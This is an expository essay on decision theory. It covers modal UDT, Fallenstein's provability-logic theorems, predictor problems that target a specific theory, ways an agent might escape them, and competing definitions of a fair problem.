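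Modal UDT is safe from spurious proofs when it analyses its own choice. Suppose PA proved that modal UDT wouldn't take the action that the search is about to reach. The search would then find a vacuous proof that this action leads to the best outcome, and modal UDT would take it. PA would have proved something false, which can't happen because its axioms are true. PA may still prove that the agent won't take an action that comes later in the search, but by then the agent has found a way to get the best outcome.

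Now let Omega target modal UDT with two buttons. Left is action 1 and right is action 2. Omega pays $2,000 for pressing the button that modal UDT doesn't press and $1,000 for pressing the one it does. When modal UDT is the player, PA proves that it will match itself and get $1,000. The search goes as follows:

| What modal UDT tries to prove | What a proof would require | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If I press left, I get $2,000 | A proof that I don't press left | No proof |
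| If I press right, I get $2,000 | A proof that I don't press right | No proof |
| If I press left, I get $1,000 | Nothing more, since $1,000 is certain | Proof found, so it presses left |

Modal UDT therefore presses left, which is also its default action, and gets $1,000. A rule that always presses right gets $2,000.

PA cannot prove that modal UDT presses left here. If we solve the equations for its choice, the sentence "modal UDT presses left" turns out to be equivalent to

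□⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥

In words, either PA is inconsistent or PA does not prove its own inconsistency. The second half is true because PA proves no falsehoods, but PA can't prove the whole sentence. An agent that knows only what PA proves therefore can't work out which button pays more.

### Extra axioms let UDT win

Fallenstein's second theorem concerns agents that know more than PA proves. Let φ be a true sentence of provability logic, and add it to PA as an axiom. The stronger system proves a sentence ψ exactly when PA proves φ → ψ. Modal UDT can therefore search for proofs in the stronger system if we replace each □ψ in its formulas with □(φ → ψ), and the result is still a theory in the framework. The theorem is that for every provably extensional problem, there is a true φ with which modal UDT gets the best outcome that any agent can get there. (Fallenstein describes φ as a finite set of axioms,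 but "and" can join them into one sentence.)

In a fair problem, each action i leads to the same outcome, f(i), whoever takes it. The proof chooses φ to be the list of these facts: action 1 leads to f(1), action 2 leads to f(2), and so on. Let j* be the best outcome on the list and i* the first action that leads to it.

The search can then prove "if I take action i*, outcome j* occurs". An agent that takes i* does the same as the constant rule that takes i*. GL proves that the problem is extensional, so both get the same outcome, and by φ that outcome is j*.

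The search also mustn't stop earlier at a worse action. If it did, it would have found a proof that some action leads to some outcome, and the agent would take that action. Because the axioms are true, the agent would then get that outcome. But no agent can get anything better than j*, and no action before i* leads to j*, so the search reaches i* and returns it.

In the two-button problem, φ contains the facts that left pays $1,000 and right pays $2,000. Together these amount to the fact that ordinary modal UDT presses left. The strengthened agent is a different program from the one Omega simulated, so it doesn't have to match that program's choice. It proves that right pays $2,000, so it presses right and gets the money.

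*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* weakens this requirement, which may seem to give the agent the answer. Modal UDT does at least as well as a rival theory on a provably extensional problem if its axioms let it prove what the rival does there and what the rival gets. A comment on the post reports a further simplification by Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff, in which the axioms needn't mention the problem. Adding ¬□ⁿ⊥ for a large enough n is sufficient, where □ⁿ stands for n boxes in a row. For n = 1, this axiom means that PA is consistent, and larger n gives stronger axioms of the same kind.

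For the two buttons, n = 2 is enough. The axiom ¬□□⊥ is the second half of the sentence equivalent to "modal UDT presses left", so an agent with this axiom can prove which button Omega's simulation pressed.

### Why the two theorems are compatible

The strengthened agent is also a theory in the framework, so the first theorem applies to it. Omega can simulate modal UDT with the axiom ¬□□⊥ and pay $2,000 for choosing differently from the simulation. The agent's search then goes as before. The $1,000 is certain, and no true axiom lets the agent prove that it won't press a button it is about to press, so it presses left. An agent with the axiom ¬□⁴⊥ instead can predict this choice and press right, but there is also a problem that targets that agent.

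The next table gives the winnings for three versions of modal UDT and for the rule of always pressing right. Each column is a problem that targets one of the three versions.

| Player | Omega targets UDT with PA alone | Omega targets UDT with ¬□²⊥ | Omega targets UDT with ¬□⁴⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDT with PA alone | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| UDT with ¬□²⊥ | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| UDT with ¬□⁴⊥ | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
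| Always press right | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

Every version of UDT loses somewhere, and every problem has a version of UDT that wins it. (For the last column, ¬□⁶⊥ is enough.) The theorems differ in what comes first:

- For every theory, there is a fair problem on which some rival beats it.
- For every fair problem, there are axioms with which modal UDT does as well as any agent can.

The claim that every decision theory fails some problem is compatible with the claim that every problem has a set of axioms that works for it. They would conflict only if one set of axioms worked for every problem. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but there is no largest whole number.

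An agent's designer can choose a huge n before the agent meets any problem, since all these axioms are true. The agent will then do as well as possible on every fair problem for which that n is large enough. Omega can still defeat it by designing a problem around the finished agent. The designer can't prevent this by adding ¬□ⁿ⊥ for every n, because no formula of the logic can contain infinitely many axioms. An agent that used all of them would fall outside the framework, but a predictor that could work out its choice could still reward everyone who chose differently.

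### Where the theorems stop

The second theorem applies only to provably extensional problems, and its conclusion fails for some simple problems in which Omega predicts by looking for proofs. Suppose Problem L pays an agent if PA proves that the agent presses left, and Problem R pays if PA proves that the agent presses right. A constant rule can win either problem, but no theory in the framework wins both.

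The reason is that a theory refers to its universe only inside boxes. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so every box would be true and the theory would press the same button in both problems. PA can prove this conditional. To win both problems, the theory would have to press left in Problem L and right in Problem R, and PA would have to prove that it did. PA would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

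Both theorems also assume deterministic agents, since exactly one action formula is true. An agent that could toss a coin hidden from Omega would need a different analysis. The theorems assume unlimited computing power too. Modal UDT must detect when no proof of any length exists, which no ordinary program can always do. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they intend their algorithm as a definition of choosing well, not as something to run. Fallenstein, Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran also proved a version of the second theorem for agents that search only for proofs up to a fixed length.

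Finally, the framework requires a theory to be a finite list of formulas in provability logic. CDT, EDT and FDT, as their defenders state them, weigh outcomes by probability, but the framework includes only a ranking of outcomes. A problem with known odds can sometimes be made to fit by treating each expected payoff as an outcome, as a commenter on Slepnev's post suggested. But Soares and Fallenstein warn that searching for proofs works badly when chance affects the outcome, because there may be no proof that an action leads to any particular result. For theories outside the framework, the claim that each one fails some problem still depends on arguments like Skalse's.

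## What can an agent do when its own theory is the one simulated?

The two theorems about targeted problems assume that the agent always takes one definite action and that the predictor can work out which. An agent that knows its own theory is the target might try to avoid meeting those conditions. Commenters on *Problematic Problems for TDT* suggested that it could choose at random, make itself slightly different from the simulated program, or switch to another theory before the game. A commenter on Fallenstein's post later argued that a fair comparison would give the target the same information and time as its rivals.

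### Tossing a coin

In the two-button problem, Omega simulates an agent and pays $2,000 for pressing the button the simulation didn't press, or $1,000 for pressing the one it did. If the agent being simulated is deterministic, it always presses the same button as its simulation and gets $1,000. If it instead presses each button with 50% probability, using random bits independent of the simulation's, it matches the simulation half the time and averages $1,500. A rival who always presses right also averages $1,500, because the simulation presses right half the time. In *Identity and quining in UDT* (2015), the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy uses the same reasoning to argue that independent random bits protect a theory from a predictor that penalises matching its prediction.

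The target has to press left and right with equal probability. If it presses left 60% of the time, it matches its simulation with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% and averages $1,480. A rival who always presses right differs from the simulation 60% of the time and averages $1,600.

But the coin helps only because Omega acts on a single run that could have gone either way. Suppose Omega instead reads the target's probabilities from its code and puts the $2,000 behind the button the target is less likely to press, or behind the left button if both are equally likely. A target that tosses a fair coin still averages $1,500, but anyone who knows the rule can press left and get $2,000. If Omega applies the same rule to ten boxes and a $1,000,000 prize, a target choosing uniformly at random averages $100,000, while its rivals get the full prize.

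One commenter wanted Omega to use repeated runs to estimate how likely the target is to choose each option. Omega's response would then change gradually as those probabilities changed, and the commenter expected some set of probabilities to be stable. Kakutani's fixed point theorem supports this. If every option's average payoff varies continuously with the target's probabilities, then for some set of probabilities the target takes only options with the highest average payoff, and no rival can do better.

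A stable choice can still leave the agent with a poor result. In Problem 1, the opaque box holds $1,000,000 only if a simulated TDT agent one-boxed. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever the TDT agent's probabilities are, so the only stable choice is always to two-box. The TDT agent then gets only $1,000, and no other agent can get more.

Not every theory clearly recommends tossing a coin. Suppose Death has predicted whether a traveller will be in Aleppo or Damascus and is waiting in the predicted city. As soon as the traveller decides on one city, the other looks safer. Schwarz's *Dicing with death* (2017) considers whether decision theory should give no recommendation when no decision is stable. It suggests that we can at least rank the unstable states by expected utility, and that deciding to randomise then ranks highest.

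Kosoy also describes a problem that independent coin tosses can't solve. Omega runs many copies of the player to measure how often they choose each option, does the same for agents that follow a target theory, XDT, and penalises the player if the frequencies closely match. An XDT player's frequencies will match whatever odds it gives its coin tosses. Kosoy's remedy is for the agent's maker to give it a random password before Omega copies it. If the password decides which of two buttons to press, all copies of the player press the same button, while XDT agents with their own passwords split about evenly between the two, so the frequencies differ.

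A commenter objected that keeping information from Omega defeats the purpose of having a predictor. Kosoy replied that the remaining class of problems still includes Newcomb's problem, where the copy Omega runs can use the player's password. The password doesn't help in the ten-box problem, because Omega looks only at XDT's overall probabilities. If the passwords make every box equally likely, the prize goes in box 1.

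### Becoming a slightly different program

Another suggestion was TDT-prime, an agent identical to TDT except for a trivial change that stops Omega from recognising it as a duplicate. Its inventor expected it to two-box in Problem 1 and get $1,001,000. But Omega doesn't inspect the player in that problem, so avoiding recognition makes no difference. TDT-prime has to establish for itself that its choice is independent of the simulated one, and a trivial change may not be enough for that.

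Alice and Bob, from the same discussion, show how an agent might use a trivial difference. They are TDT programs that differ only in a comment in the source code, which gives the program's name. Omega announces that it simulated Alice, and each program can read its own code. Both follow this rule:

```
def choose(my_code, simulated_code):
    if my_code == simulated_code:
        return "one-box"       # I may be the simulation
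    else:
        return "two-box"       # I am certainly not
```

Alice finds that the codes match, so she one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. The simulated Alice heard the same announcement and one-boxed too. Bob finds a difference, so he two-boxes and gets $1,001,000. If both programs ignored comments, Alice and Bob would each get $1,000,000.

A critic replied that because Bob treats Alice as a copy of himself and cooperates with her in a prisoner's dilemma, he shouldn't treat her as someone else when Omega simulates her. But two agents can reason identically and still face different problems. In the prisoner's dilemma, each sees an opponent with the same algorithm and a different comment, so they receive similar inputs and make the same choice. In Problem 1, the simulated Alice saw her own code, while Bob sees someone else's. An agent can therefore choose independently of a program that reasons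 exactly as it does, as long as the program received a different input and the agent can tell.

One suggestion is that the agent should test whether it is in a simulation, perhaps by looking at the stars or counting the errors that cosmic rays cause in its memory. If the test worked, the simulated agent could one-box and the real one could two-box and get $1,001,000. Omega can prevent this by holding the game in a sealed room and simulating the room too.

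Omega can beat Bob by simulating Bob, or by not revealing which code it ran. Suppose it picks one of 2,000 versions of TDT at random and keeps the choice secret, so each version has a 0.05% chance of being simulated. If a version considers only the effect of its own choice, one-boxing adds 0.05% × $1,000,000 = $500 to its expected winnings and costs it $1,000, so it two-boxes. When every version reasons this way, the box is empty and they all get $1,000. If they treat their choices as linked, they all one-box and get $1,000,000, but CDT agents get $1,001,000 by two-boxing.

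In the ten-box problem, a commenter proposed adding a random bit to each TDT agent's code in advance. Agents with one value (TDT-A) always take box 1, and agents with the other (TDT-B) always take box 2. If Omega simulates a TDT-A agent, boxes 2 to 10 tie at zero probability of being chosen, and the prize goes in box 2. If it simulates a TDT-B agent, the prize goes in box 1. A TDT agent wins whenever its bit differs from the simulated agent's, which is half the time. A rival who doesn't know the simulated agent's bit can do no better, so both average $500,000.

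The method can also backfire. If Omega repeatedly simulates a "new-born" agent that hasn't yet received its bit, it sees boxes 1 and 2 chosen equally often and the other eight never chosen. It then puts the prize in box 3, which no TDT agent takes, so the agent's chance of winning falls from 10% to zero. Any rival who can follow the calculation wins every time.

drnickbone later found a case in which the target does much better. Each agent's code determines an unlucky number from 1 to 10, and the agent takes the box with that number less often than any other. Omega simulates one agent chosen at random and shows its code to the player, but shows the simulated agent some other random code. The prize is then in the box with the simulated agent's unlucky number, so the player takes that box almost every time, unless it is also the player's own unlucky number. The player wins nearly always in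 the nine cases out of ten where the numbers differ, and about 10% of the time when they are the same. Its overall chance is about 91%. A rival still wins every time. If Omega instead shows the simulated agent its own code, that agent takes each box with equal probability, so the prize is in box 1. A player with different code can then take box 1 and win every time, and only a player with exactly the simulated code is held to 10%.

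### Changing theory before the game

drnickbone asked whether a TDT agent that expected to meet these problems would want to turn itself into a CDT agent first. That would be awkward for TDT, whose followers aren't supposed to need such preparations. A commenter answered that the simulated agent would convert too. Both would then two-box, and the real agent would get only $1,000.

This answer is correct if the simulated agent gets the same warning and the same chance to convert, which depends on when the simulation starts. Omega says only that it simulated a TDT agent facing the boxes. If the simulation starts with Omega's announcement, the simulated agent can't convert beforehand, so it one-boxes. A real player who converted before the announcement can then take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

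An agent that converts to CDT gets $999,000 less in the ordinary Newcomb's problem and only $1,000 more in Problem 1, so converting pays only if the agent expects to meet Problem 1 more than 999 times as often. With the ten boxes, the agent gains $900,000 on average by converting if it can then work out where the prize is, so that problem needs to be only about 1.11 times as common as Newcomb's.

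The agent could avoid this drawback with a narrower change, keeping TDT for everything except problems in which Omega reports having simulated an ordinary TDT agent. It might not have to rewrite its code. If it remembers a warning that the simulated agent never received, it can tell its own situation from the simulated agent's, just as Bob can. Omega can respond by starting its simulation earlier or by simulating the altered agent.

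### The anti-Newcomb problem

Kosoy's anti-Newcomb problem is Problem 1 with UDT in place of TDT, so a UDT player gets $1,000,000 and a CDT player gets $1,001,000. Kosoy points out that a UDT agent would change itself here if it could, and takes this as a sign that something is wrong with the usual form of UDT.

She traces the fault to how a UDT agent locates itself in the world. It looks for its own source code, so it counts Omega's simulation as itself. But someone who builds an AI to run a robot knows that the AI is inside the robot, and has no reason to let it identify with some other program that happens to have the same code. Kosoy therefore has the agent consider its origin. A "precursor", which may be a programmer or an earlier version of the agent, produces the agent that plays. The two rules differ in what the agent imagines changing when it compares policies, where U is the payoff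 and π is a policy:

- UDT: choose the π that maximises E(U | my code computes π)
- Kosoy's version: choose the π that maximises E(U | my precursor produced a lookup table for π)

A lookup table lists an answer for every input. Kosoy uses one because the agent might otherwise suspect that its precursor had produced an agent that reasons by her rule. If Omega was simulating that rule, the agent would again see its choice as linked to the simulation and could one-box.

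| Problem | UDT player | Player using Kosoy's rule | CDT player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Omega simulates UDT | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Omega simulates Kosoy's rule | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, Omega simulates whatever agent the precursor produced, so the best policy is to one-box. When Omega simulates UDT instead, the agent the precursor produced has no effect on the opaque box, so the best policy is to two-box.

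The last row, where a player using Kosoy's rule two-boxes and gets $1,000, is the most controversial. Kosoy accepts this result because the precursor can't change what her rule recommends. The box will be empty whatever agent the precursor builds, and no other agent would earn more. A commenter objected that agents using the rule could get $1,000,000 instead of $1,000 if the rule recommended one-boxing. Kosoy answered that the correct algorithm is the one a rational precursor should build.

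Oddly, under her answer, the player gets $1,000,000 if Omega copied its code from the player and $1,000 if Omega wrote it independently, even though Omega may run exactly the same code as the player in both the first row and the last. Kosoy's rule avoids losing to its rivals in the anti-Newcomb problem, but, like CDT, it does so partly by giving up money that a one-boxing theory would have collected.

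Dai raised the further difficulty that an agent with more computing power than its precursor could simulate the precursor and learn what it produced. The agent would then have to ask what would follow if the precursor had produced something else, even though the agent would know that it hadn't. Kosoy suggested that the agent could evaluate policies using only as much computing power as the precursor had.

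### Equal information and equal time

The commenter on Fallenstein's post thought that a targeted agent loses only because its rivals think for longer. A rival has to run the target's whole calculation to find out what the target does, and then calculate further, so it is unsurprising that a CDT agent with eleven years to think can beat a UDT agent with ten. The commenter therefore proposed a weaker standard, under which UDT only has to do as well as a rival after learning what the rival does.

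In the two-button problem, a real agent that learns its rival presses right can press right too and get $2,000, provided Omega's simulated agent doesn't receive the same tip. But extra thinking time doesn't explain every rival's success. An agent that always presses right wins without calculating anything, and a CDT agent in Problem 1 takes both boxes without working out what the simulated agent did.

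The commenter soon found a counterexample based on Newcomb's problem. Omega simulates a UDT agent that has learned that the CDT agent two-boxes. The probability that Omega fills the opaque box equals the probability that this simulated agent one-boxes. The real UDT agent has the same information as the simulated one.

| Chance that the informed UDT agent one-boxes | UDT agent's average | CDT agent's average |
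|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| 50% | $500,500 | $501,000 |
| 0% | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The UDT agent does best by one-boxing, but the CDT agent then earns $1,000 more. Knowing that the CDT agent two-boxes doesn't help, because if the UDT agent does the same, the box is empty. The UDT agent can avoid earning less than the CDT agent only by two-boxing, which lowers its own payoff by $999,000.

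Omega also could not truthfully tell the UDT agent that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. If the agent believed this, it would two-box. The simulated agent hears the same thing, so it would two-box too, and the statement would be false.

In the ten-box problem, a tiny change in the target's probabilities can move the prize to a different box. The commenter asked whether a targeted problem needs such a jump. The example shows that it doesn't, because the averages in the table change smoothly.

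### Can any escape defeat every targeted problem?

A coin is enough to equalise the players in the two-button problem if Omega relies on a single run. Alice and Bob's rule works in Problem 1 for every version except the simulated one, and Kosoy's rule prevents its followers from being beaten in the anti-Newcomb problem. None of these protects an agent if Omega designs the ten-box problem around the finished agent, including its coin and any secret bits or password.

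Omega can calculate how likely the agent is to take each box without learning the agent's secrets, by averaging over every secret the agent might have. It can then put the prize in the least likely box. The agent's chance of winning is at most 10%, while a rival who can repeat the calculation wins every time.

A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* suggested that an agent with a device that solves the halting problem might be an exception, if Omega has no such device. Omega couldn't simulate this agent, so it couldn't deliberately build a problem around the agent's choices. But no ordinary computer could run the agent either, and an Omega with a sufficiently powerful device of its own could target it again.

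## Can fairness be defined so that these problems are excluded and Newcomb's is not?

No agent can escape every predictor that targets it, so defenders of a theory usually argue that targeted problems shouldn't count. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory does best in every setting. They claim only that FDT appears to beat CDT and EDT in fair problems, and they leave open whether anyone can formalise "fair". The definition they need would count Newcomb's problem as fair but exclude Discrimination, where Omega inspects the player, and Problem 1, where Omega simulates a TDT agent whoever is playing. It would also have to classify a harder case, Agent Simulates Predictor.

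### A predictor weaker than its player

Omega normally has enough computing power to run the agent. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem devised by Gary Drescher, the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't run the agent from start to finish, so it looks for general facts about what the agent's code will do. The agent can run the predictor without starting the endless loop that defeated `peeker`, because the predictor never runs the agent.

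Once the agent has run the predictor, it knows what the opaque box holds, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether that box is full or empty. The predictor can foresee that the agent will take both without following every step, so it leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A slower agent that couldn't run the predictor might have one-boxed and got $1,000,000.

*Agents That Can Predict Their Newcomb Predictor* (2015) gives an exact version, based on a model by Slepnev, and a contrasting case that turns out well. The agent and Omega both search for proofs. One uses PA and can search proofs of any length, while the other uses ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, but only searches proofs up to a fixed length. ZFC can prove that PA proves no falsehoods. The agent chooses as modal UDT does, trying the best payoff first. Omega fills the box only if it proves that the agent one-boxes.

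| Agent's proofs | Omega's proofs | Agent's choice | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC, limited length | PA, any length | One-box | $1,000,000 |
| PA, any length | ZFC, limited length | Two-box | $1,000 |

An agent that reasons in ZFC can prove that it one-boxes exactly when PA proves that it one-boxes. If PA proves that the agent one-boxes, then the agent does, because PA proves no falsehoods. If the agent one-boxes, PA can prove this by tracing the agent's calculation step by step. The agent concludes that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, and takes one box.

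An agent that reasons in PA and has unlimited time can trace Omega's search instead. If Omega fills the box, the agent proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. If Omega leaves it empty, the agent proves that two-boxing pays $1,000 and finds no proof of anything better. The agent takes both boxes in either case. This has a short proof in ZFC, so Omega leaves the box empty.

One commenter thought this agent might be right to two-box, since it can't prove from its own axioms that Omega's axioms are consistent. The commenter still worried that the agent proves one-boxing would pay nothing but does not prove that it would pay $1,000,000.

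Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which superior prediction is a handicap in much the same way. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The agent can fully simulate the human. The human doesn't quite know how UDT works but has heard that it predicts very well, so he writes 9, confident that the agent will foresee this and write 1. The agent does, and gets $1 to his $9. (Soares and Fallenstein credit the game to Slepnev, but Dai thinks that he himself was the first to use it against UDT.)

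Given that the human has written 9, the agent's best reply is 1. But a program that always writes 5 would do better against a human who knew that it did, because his best reply would then be 5. The game is fair to UDT if the human writes 9 because the agent's policy is to accept whatever is left, since the agent could have done better with a different policy. It is unfair if he would write 9 against anything called "UDT", however it plays.

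### Payoffs that depend only on choices and policies

Writers on FDT and its relatives commonly call a problem fair if payoffs depend only on the agents' choices and policies, not directly on their algorithms. This definition is close to Yudkowsky's notion of a decision-determined problem and to Fallenstein's provable extensionality.

Newcomb's problem passes, because Omega cares only about what the player will do. Discrimination fails. More surprisingly, Agent Simulates Predictor also fails, even though its predictor also cares only about what the player will do. It fails because two programs that make the same choice can receive different payoffs depending on how they make it. In the version where Omega searches short ZFC proofs, a program that simply returns "one-box" gets $1,000,000, but a program that reaches the same answer through a calculation too complicated for Omega to follow gets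 nothing.

It seems harsh to call this predictor unfair, because any realistic predictor is less accurate for some people than for others. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, judges passengers by their blushes, and some people blush more than others. Applied strictly, the definition excludes all such predictors and keeps only those that are equally likely to be wrong about everyone who makes the same choice.

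Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. The first condition excludes problems in which someone lies to the agent about the payoffs. The second excludes Newcomb's Revenge, where the reward depends on what the agent would do in a different problem. Agent Simulates Predictor is hard to classify because it is unclear whether running the predictor counts as behaviour. If it does, the test allows Omega to treat an agent that runs the predictor differently from one that doesn't.

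Problem 1 passes both tests, and no adjustment to them will exclude it. Once Omega has run its simulation, every player chooses between $1,000,000 for one box and $1,001,000 for two. A machine with two buttons that pay those sums offers the same choice. The payoffs depend on the player in the same way in both cases, so a definition based only on this dependence must count both as fair or both as unfair. To exclude Problem 1 but not the machine, a definition must be based on something else, such as where the payoffs came from or what the player believes about them.

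### Banning problems that mention a theory

One obvious rule allows a problem to refer to the player but not to any particular decision theory. Under this rule, Newcomb's problem and Agent Simulates Predictor are fair because each predictor analyses whoever is playing. The rule excludes Discrimination and Problem 1, as well as Skalse's schema, which mentions a theory without simulating it.

This rule gives the results a defender of FDT would want, but it is easy to evade. Suppose Omega fills the box according to the output of a long program it found in an old file. Omega shows every player the code and mentions no theory. If the program happens to give the same answers as a TDT agent, and a TDT player can prove this, that player will take one box and get $1,000,000, while everyone else takes both and gets $1,001,000. Omega doesn't need to know that it has targeted anyone. By Rice's theorem,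 no general procedure can check every program for such a match.

We could tighten the rule by banning any program that matches a theory, whatever its name. But then a prisoner's dilemma against a particular TDT agent would be unfair, since only a TDT player would face a program that matches its own theory. Worse, nearly any program that returns a choice matches some conceivable theory. The one-line program `return "one-box"` matches the theory that everyone should always one-box. To make the ban workable, we would need a list of theories the rule should protect, but we wanted a definition of fairness partly to help us decide which theories are good.

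### Giving each theory its own version

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest keeping such problems but changing the comparison. They imagine a game in which someone has a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while Carl, a CDT agent, and Eve, an EDT agent, might win. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this intuitively unfair to Fiona, although the outcome depends only on the player's behaviour in the game. They propose comparing her result in "act differently from Fiona" with Carl's result in "act differently from Carl".

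In the two-button version, where matching pays $1,000, Fiona and Carl would each get $1,000 if both always give definite answers. With ten boxes and a prize in the one the target is least likely to take, no player has more than a 10% chance of winning when they are the target. Discrimination becomes a game in which Omega penalizes whatever theory the player runs, so everyone takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

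Problem 1 changes more. If Omega simulates the player's own theory, `tdt_agent` becomes `agent` in the listing, and the result is Newcomb's problem. The TDT agent gets $1,000,000 and the CDT agent gets $1,000, so TDT goes from losing by $1,000 to winning by $999,000. A causal decision theorist will object that this change replaces a game CDT won with one whose fairness to CDT is in dispute.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know how to translate problems in a principled and general way, or whether every problem has a counterpart for every theory. Two reasonable methods of translation can disagree, as they do for the variant of Problem 1 in which a coin decides whether Omega simulates a CDT or a TDT agent. If we swap the two theories, we get the same problem, and CDT players who are sure they are real still do better than TDT players. If we instead have Omega simulate the player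 whichever way the coin lands, we get Newcomb's problem, and TDT wins.

There may be no definite version of Fiona's game for Carl. Whatever he expects his copy to do, he prefers to do the opposite, and then has to revise his expectation. Yudkowsky and Soares describe four ways a CDT agent might get out of a similar loop when Death has predicted which city he will choose. He could hold on to a false belief about his own plans, keep revising until time runs out, stop after a set number of revisions, or let a pseudorandom source decide. "Act differently from Carl" is an incomplete description until we specify which of these methods Omega's copy of Carl uses.

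### Are the players facing the same problem?

Some readers of Problem 1 objected that TDT agents and CDT agents don't really face the same problem. Skalse makes this objection precise by distinguishing three kinds of sameness:

- Physical: the states and available acts are the same, the acts have the same consequences, and the outcomes are worth the same to each agent.
- Experiential: the agents observe the same things before they decide.
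- Epistemic: the agents assign the same probability to every proposition when they decide.

Agents in the same physical situation are usually in the same epistemic state too, but they may not be in DP(XDT), where an opaque box is empty if the theory XDT permits taking it and otherwise holds $2,000. A follower of XDT and a follower of its rival YDT are offered the same two boxes with the same contents. If they know which theories they follow, though, their own choices give them different evidence. The follower of XDT treats taking the opaque box as a sign that XDT permits it and that the box is therefore empty, while the follower of YDT has no reason to. If only agents in the same epistemic state face the same problem, YDT's followers haven't done better than XDT's on the same problem, and the argument against XDT fails.

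Skalse points out that this defence also rules out some familiar comparisons in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent and a CDT agent who know their own theories can predict their own choices and infer what the opaque box holds. The EDT agent is confident that it is full and the CDT agent that it is empty, so they too face different problems. One-boxers could then cite the EDT agent's million against CDT only if the agents can't predict their own choices.

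Taken literally, the requirement that agents facing the same problem have the same beliefs excludes far more than this. Two agents who know that they follow different theories disagree about the proposition "I follow CDT", so they could never face the same problem, even if it were a simple choice between two ordinary buttons. Limiting the requirement to beliefs that bear on the payoffs would still exclude Newcomb's problem, because the agents can have different beliefs about what is in the opaque box, and those beliefs bear on the payoffs.

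Matching beliefs aren't enough for fairness either. Players in Discrimination who don't know which theory they run may all have the same beliefs about the box, and Omega still empties it for some of them. A definition of fairness that requires players to have the same beliefs would therefore also need a test of payoffs.

The table gives the results for the four cases.

| Candidate definition | Newcomb's problem | Discrimination | Problem 1 | Agent Simulates Predictor |
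|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs depend only on choices and policies | Fair | Unfair | Fair | Unfair |
| Accurate beliefs, and outcomes set only by behaviour in the dilemma at hand | Fair | Unfair | Fair | Fair only if running the predictor counts as behaviour |
| No mention of a particular theory | Fair | Unfair | Unfair, but Omega can evade the rule | Fair |
| Each theory plays its own translated version | No change | Everyone gets $1,000 | Becomes Newcomb's problem | No change |
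| Players must share an epistemic state | Comparable only if players can't predict their own choices | Comparable only if players don't know their own theories | Comparable only if players don't know their own theories | Not comparable once one player has run the predictor |

### Does repeated play make Agent Simulates Predictor fair?

Slepnev has defined three classes of fair problem for UDT, which he regards as basically equivalent. The first consists of single-player games drawn as a tree of choices, the second of programs that can consult a halting oracle (an imaginary device that reports whether any given program will finish), and the third of formulas in provability logic. Agent Simulates Predictor doesn't translate into any of them, because it depends on who runs out of computing time and these classes have no such limits. Slepnev has not found a suitable class of ordinary programs,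 and he considers this an open question.

Others have defended the fairness of Newcomb's problem by imagining a long series of rounds. In each round, the agent and the predictor have enough computing power to know what happened in all earlier rounds. The predictor is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before it can prove them and refines these probabilities as it finds patterns. If an agent keeps one-boxing, the predictor will learn to predict this however complicated the agent's code is, so only the agent's policy matters in the long run.

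The predictor may not need real rounds, since a logical inductor can learn from similar cases that it calculates. But an agent facing the last such problem it expects to meet has no future rounds to protect, so it has an incentive to take both boxes, and a good predictor may predict that.

Repetition has no comparable effect on Problem 1. If Omega simulates the same inexperienced TDT agent every time, the opaque box is always full, and a player that learns from experience will discover that two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Omega can prevent this by giving the simulated agent the TDT player's whole history. The TDT player then finds that the box is full exactly when it one-boxes, so it keeps one-boxing. A rival with a different program still earns $1,000 more per round by two-boxing.

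Dai doubts that Agent Simulates Predictor is worth excluding. He thinks it is a distilled version of real bargaining, much as Newcomb's problem is a distilled prisoner's dilemma, and that a decision theory could learn to handle it. Someone replied that doing well on such problems probably means doing badly on others. Dai answered that if one theory suits these problems and another suits the rest, a third could work out which kind it faces and apply the right one. That may work in Agent Simulates Predictor, where the predictor targets no particular theory, but it fails against a predictor that can simulate the combined theory and target it.

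### Starting from a class of problems

Another approach is to specify a class of problems exactly and find which theories do well across it. Daniel Hintze's 2014 work uses the idea of dominance over a problem class. One theory dominates another if it does well on every problem where the other does well, and on some where the other does badly. The results depend heavily on the class. If it contains all of Fallenstein's provably extensional problems, her first theorem implies that no theory in her framework dominates every rival.

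The forum user orthonormal has proposed four cases that any definition should get right:

- Newcomb's problem is fair, whether Omega is perfect or errs 1% of the time.
- It is unfair for Omega to fill the box according to whether the player consciously endorses one-boxing, since a player might endorse it and then misread the instructions.
- A prisoner's dilemma is fair if the players respond to each other's predicted choices, both in that game and in other fair ones.
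- A prisoner's dilemma is unfair if the players respond to predicted choices in unfair games.

The case of other fair games accommodates PrudentBot, a program that cooperates with you only if you would cooperate with it and defect against a program that always defects. The case of unfair games closes a loophole. If BlueEyedBot cooperates only with blue-eyed agents, and MetaBlueEyedBot cooperates with anyone who cooperates with BlueEyedBot, then MetaBlueEyedBot can favor blue-eyed agents without ever checking anyone's eyes.

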